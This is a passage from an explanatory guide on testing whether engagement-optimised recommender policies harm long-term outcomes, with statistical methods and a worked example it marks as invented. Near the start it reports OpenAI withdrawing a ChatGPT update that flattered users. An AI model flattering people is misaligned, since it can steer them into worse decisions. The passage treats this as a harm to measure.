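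The case shows that a model with an obvious fault can pass short tests, but OpenAI didn't measure a reversal like Facebook's. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could learn whether it would have made people use ChatGPT less, and its account describes no long-term holdout. People might have used a flattering chatbot more for months, and the update would then also have passed a holdout that measured only return visits. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have needed to measure something else, such as whether people made worse decisions after following the chatbot's advice.

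## Reading the results and deciding what to do

A finished test gives an operator a difference on the proxy and a difference on the target outcome, each with a margin of error. Before interpreting them, the operator should check that the groups have the planned sizes. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wikimedia test in which rounding the corners of a donation box had an apparent effect of −15%. The people running the test found this implausibly large and asked a statistician, who noticed that the treatment group's share of the data had varied between 50% and 100% instead of staying at 50%. A bug in the assignment or the recording had invalidated the test.

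### Four patterns

The table shows how each pattern of results bears on three of the four possible explanations for narrowing:

| Deployed policy, compared with the alternative | The best items won | Proxy exploitation | Too little data on other items | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead on proxy and target | Likely | Unlikely, relative to this alternative | Possible | Whether a better-informed policy would do better still |
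| Ahead on proxy, level on target | Unlikely | Likely, in a mild form | Possible | Whether the test was too small or too short to find a difference |
| Ahead on proxy, behind on target | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Which stage or reward term causes the harm |
| Level or behind on both | Unlikely | Unlikely, because the proxy hasn't risen | Likely if behind | Whether the alternative benefited from novelty, or a software fault held the policy back |

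None of these patterns can rule out the remaining explanation, that creators of other kinds of content have given up. Both policies choose from the same catalogue, so the operator would need to split creators as well as users to test for this.

The column on missing data often reads "possible" because a policy can exploit its proxy and also have too little data on neglected items. A random slice of traffic helps separate these two problems. Suppose the model predicted that people would watch neglected clips for 20 seconds, but they watched for 30. The model had too little data on those clips. If it had correctly predicted 30 seconds, and viewers also found the clips more worthwhile than the favored ones, the problem would be the proxy.

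The cause may also be a bug. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Netflix where one item's measured performance suddenly dropped while similar content stayed fairly stable. The drop led the team to a fault that had misattributed the item's positive labels in the model.

### When "level" means level

A difference that isn't statistically significant may be close to zero, or the test may have been too small to detect it. To show that a difference is negligible, the operator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple method, which is to calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within that threshold on either side of zero.

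Suppose the smallest loss or gain in active users that matters is 0.4 percentage points. An interval from −0.2 to +0.3 shows that any difference is too small to matter. An interval from −0.7 to +0.2 also includes zero, but it doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter. An interval from −0.35 to −0.05 shows a real loss that is too small to matter. If the operator only needs to rule out serious harm, the whole interval just has to lie above −0.4.

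The margin should be set before the analyst sees the data and based on something concrete, such as the revenue from 0.4% of users. An analyst who sets it afterward can choose one just wide enough to make the policy look harmless.

### One service, three instruments

Suppose a video service with 40 million users trains its policy on watch time. Over a year, reaction clips, in which people film themselves watching other videos, have grown from 30% to 70% of impressions. The operator wants users to be active six months from now. It also asks a random sample of viewers whether a clip was worth their time. The service and all the results below are invented.

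In the random slice of traffic, the system chooses with equal probability between the ranker's top reaction clip and its top clip in another style. Reweighting the log of these choices gives an estimate of how the service would do if reaction clips could fill at most 40% of each feed. There is also a holdout group of 120,000 users who have had a newest-first feed for six months.

| Instrument | Comparison | Proxy | Target |
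|---|---|---|---|
| Random slice | Reaction clips against other clips | 33 seconds watched against 30 | 58% worth their time against 63% |
| Reweighted log | Deployed policy against capped policy | 34.0 seconds against 33.1 | 60.0% worth their time against 61.5% |
| Six-month holdout | Deployed policy against newest first | 22% more watch time | 60.0% still active against 56.1% |

The slice has 10,000 survey answers for each kind of clip, so the margin of error on the five-point gap is about 1.4 points. The model had also predicted the 30 seconds for other clips almost exactly, so it had enough data about them.

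In the reweighted log, every choice had a propensity of 0.5, so each matching row gets a weight of 2. The deployed policy scores 1.5 points lower on the survey, with a margin of about 0.7 if the two policies would choose differently in 30% of slots.

Some published evidence indicates that such estimates can match live results. Guo and colleagues at Netflix used exploration logs to estimate how much engagement the service would lose if it removed particular rows of titles from its homepage. In 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. However, those tests measured engagement, and estimates can track the variation between tests while getting the size of each loss wrong. Lee and colleagues treat offline estimates as grounds for rejecting a candidate or testing it live, but not for launching it.

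The slice and the log suggest that the policy is exploiting watch time, but the holdout shows it ahead on both the proxy and the target. The analysts check four possible sources of this disagreement.

The analysts first check whether the unit of randomization explains the conflict. The slice randomized slots and measured opinions of individual clips, while the holdout randomized users and measured whether they stayed. People might like the individual clips less and still prefer the service as a whole. The analysts therefore ask the slice's survey question in both holdout groups, about clips drawn at random from each person's feed. Under the deployed policy, 60% of answers are positive, compared with 52% under newest first. More people have left the newest-first group, and if they were the unhappiest, their departure should have raised that group's score. The deployed policy still scores higher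 on the slice's question, so the change of unit does not explain the conflict.

Leakage could also explain some of the deployed policy's lead. Creators have spent years uploading to a ranked feed that hides their weaker clips, and a newest-first feed shows them all. A larger holdout would not remove this bias. In a numerical example in *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024), interference between groups pushed an ordinary test's false positive rate toward 100% as the experiment grew. To prepare for this problem, the operator had limited a random half of the held-out users to three clips a day from any one creator. The deployed policy leads by 4.4 points against the held-out users without the limit and by 3.4 against those with it. The weak clips exaggerate the policy's lead, but limiting them leaves most of it in place.

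It may also be too early to judge the outcome, because people can take months to leave, while survey answers arrive within seconds. The deployed policy led by 2.0 points after one month, 3.5 after three and 3.9 after six, roughly as expected if half of the remaining effect appeared each month. If users were gradually tiring of the policy, its lead should have started to shrink. A much later reversal is still possible, but these readings show no sign of one.

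The remaining explanation, the comparison policy, is why the results differ. The slice compared styles among the ranker's own best choices, while the holdout compared the whole ranker with a feed that had almost no ranking. Both results are right, because ranking helps people find clips they value, but the excess of reaction clips takes away part of the benefit.

To confirm this, the operator puts another 120,000 users on the capped policy for six months. People on the deployed policy watch 2.5% more than those on the capped policy, but the share still active is 0.5 percentage points lower (95% interval: 0.2 to 0.8 points lower). In this comparison, the deployed policy does better on the proxy but worse on the target. The loss may still be smaller than the 0.4 points the operator said would matter. If the operator had compared the two policies from the start, it would have had this answer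 six months sooner.

### How likely the harm is to be real

A test result showing harm is weaker evidence when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of the policies tested harm the target, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting harm when it exists and a 2.5% chance of a false positive when it doesn't. Among 1,000 policies, 50 are harmful, and the test detects 40 of them. It also gives false positives for about 24 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 64 positive results, or about 63%, are correct.

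If h is the share of policies that do harm, p the test's power and f its rate of false harmful results, the chance that a harmful result is real is

hp / [hp + (1 − h)f]

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies the same calculation to improvements. About 8% of the ideas that Airbnb's search team tested succeeded. At that rate, 26% of statistically significant improvements would be false positives in tests with 80% power, and 59% in tests with 20% power.

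The table applies the calculation to harm, using 2.5% for false harmful results throughout:

| Policies that do harm | Power | Chance of harm after a harmful result | Chance of harm after any other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 63% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 17% |

For ordinary product changes, it is reasonable to start with a low probability of a reversal because published reversals are rare. The probability should be higher for policies that change the quality of what people see, since Sigerson and colleagues list these among the exceptions. A ranker that has selected for engagement for years may have selected against the quality that keeps people coming back. Some participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found the conflict between engagement and quality stronger for political and health content.

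The 20% in the table is an illustrative rate, since nobody has published one for narrowed rankers. If it were right, the invented service's result would have about an 89% chance of being real. The chance should be higher than that, because the estimated loss is 3.5 standard errors from zero, while the table's average includes results that barely reach significance.

Repeating the test on new users is the best way to settle remaining doubt. A second harmful result would raise the 63% to 98% if the errors in the two tests were independent. Repetition protects against bad luck, but a bias such as leakage will affect both tests if they have the same design.

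Surprising results often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues reexamined a finding, based on 919 visits, that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. They ran three tests, each with about two to three million users, and estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

### Many segments and many metrics

The 2.5% false-alarm rate applies to a single planned comparison. According to *SQR* (2018), teams closely monitor more than 100 metrics in most experiments. If an analyst checks 12 outcomes in each of ten user groups, a harmless policy will produce three false harmful results on average. If the 120 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false harmful result would be about 95%.

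Unplanned checks of the results also raise the risk of a false positive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a false effect in 37.6% of simulated studies that checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant result.

The operator should choose one main outcome, one date and a few user groups before the test begins. With five planned comparisons, dividing the 2.5% threshold by five gives 0.5% for each. Any other interesting result should be tested again before it is treated as a finding.

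The right correction also depends on how the company will use the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains the rules behind launch recommendations at Spotify. If a team launches a change when any one of several metrics improves, each extra metric adds a chance of a false success, so the threshold has to be stricter.

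Guardrails, by contrast, are metrics that must not fall by more than a set margin, and a change has to pass all of them. Adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful change to pass, so their thresholds need no correction. But it does raise the chance of rejecting a harmless change. With five independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless change would pass them all only 33% of the time. Raising each guardrail's power to 96% would bring that above 80% but require about 75% more users.

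### Choosing a response

If the policy raises the proxy but lowers the target, and its predictions for neglected items were accurate, engineers should change the reward. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought that engagement requiring more effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or following its creator, tends to be more valuable for retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for behaviors that preceded a lasting rise in activity among rarely active users. Only about 4% of these users had such a rise. The apparent effects of several shallow signals changed sign once the researchers controlled for how many items people had seen, while those of saves and deep engagement with varied content stayed positive. These are correlations, so a new reward based on them needs its own randomized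 test.

A team can also change the reward only for the content where the proxy fails. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts.

A constraint, such as the 40% cap, is quicker to introduce and easier to reverse. It suits a feed whose items are good individually but tiresome in large numbers, and it can limit harm while engineers rebuild the reward. But the ranker will still favor whatever scores best within the limit. If it has to show fewer reaction clips, it may replace them with almost identical items that the style classifier doesn't recognize.

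Wider exploration is the right response when people like neglected items more than the model predicted. It will not repair a bad proxy.

Rolling back to an earlier policy makes sense if the harm is large and that policy did better in a randomized comparison. But an old policy trained on the same proxy may narrow again. A rollback also doesn't undo follows that resulted from the newer policy's recommendations.

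If the interval includes both no effect and a loss that matters, or the effect is still growing, the operator should extend the test under a rule set in advance. The method in *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) estimates the chance that a test will succeed if it runs to completion, and stops the test when that chance falls below 10% or rises above 90%. In a comparison of stopping rules on 345 experiments, one simple rule that made no allowance for repeated checks would have launched 78 changes, 50 of which would have had no clear effect at completion. The predictive rule would have launched 26, eight of which would have had no clear effect.

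### Confirming the response without creating a new proxy

In the invented case, the operator launches the cap and asks engineers to give less weight to watch time and more to saves in the reward. It also keeps a new random group on the old policy to measure the effect of these changes. The gain may be less than 0.5 points, because the result that prompted them may have been partly luck.

The operator should monitor the whole system for months, because people's reactions to the response will enter the training data. This seems to have happened with the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied.

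The operator could train the ranker on predicted answers to the survey that exposed the problem, and these may be a better reward than watch time. But once they are in the reward, a rise in the predicted score no longer shows that the fix worked. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used item surveys with models that predict the answers. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the answers, but a policy that maximizes the predictions still has plenty of room to raise them without satisfying people.

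An outcome can stop being an independent check on the ranking system even if engineers never train on it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish metrics in the ranking formula from those that companies use to approve launches, judge teams against a holdout, or set companywide goals. Choosing launches by survey score also optimizes for the survey, but more slowly. The team may end up favoring versions that raise the score without satisfying people better, such as one that asks for ratings only after people finish a clip.

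The operator should therefore keep at least one outcome out of the reward, the launch criteria and the teams' targets, and measure it only on planned dates. The invented service could hold back its six-month activity figure and a differently worded survey, emailed to a random sample of everyone originally assigned to each policy. If the predicted survey score keeps rising while both of these outcomes stay flat, the ranker has probably started to exploit the prediction, and engineers should reduce the prediction's weight.
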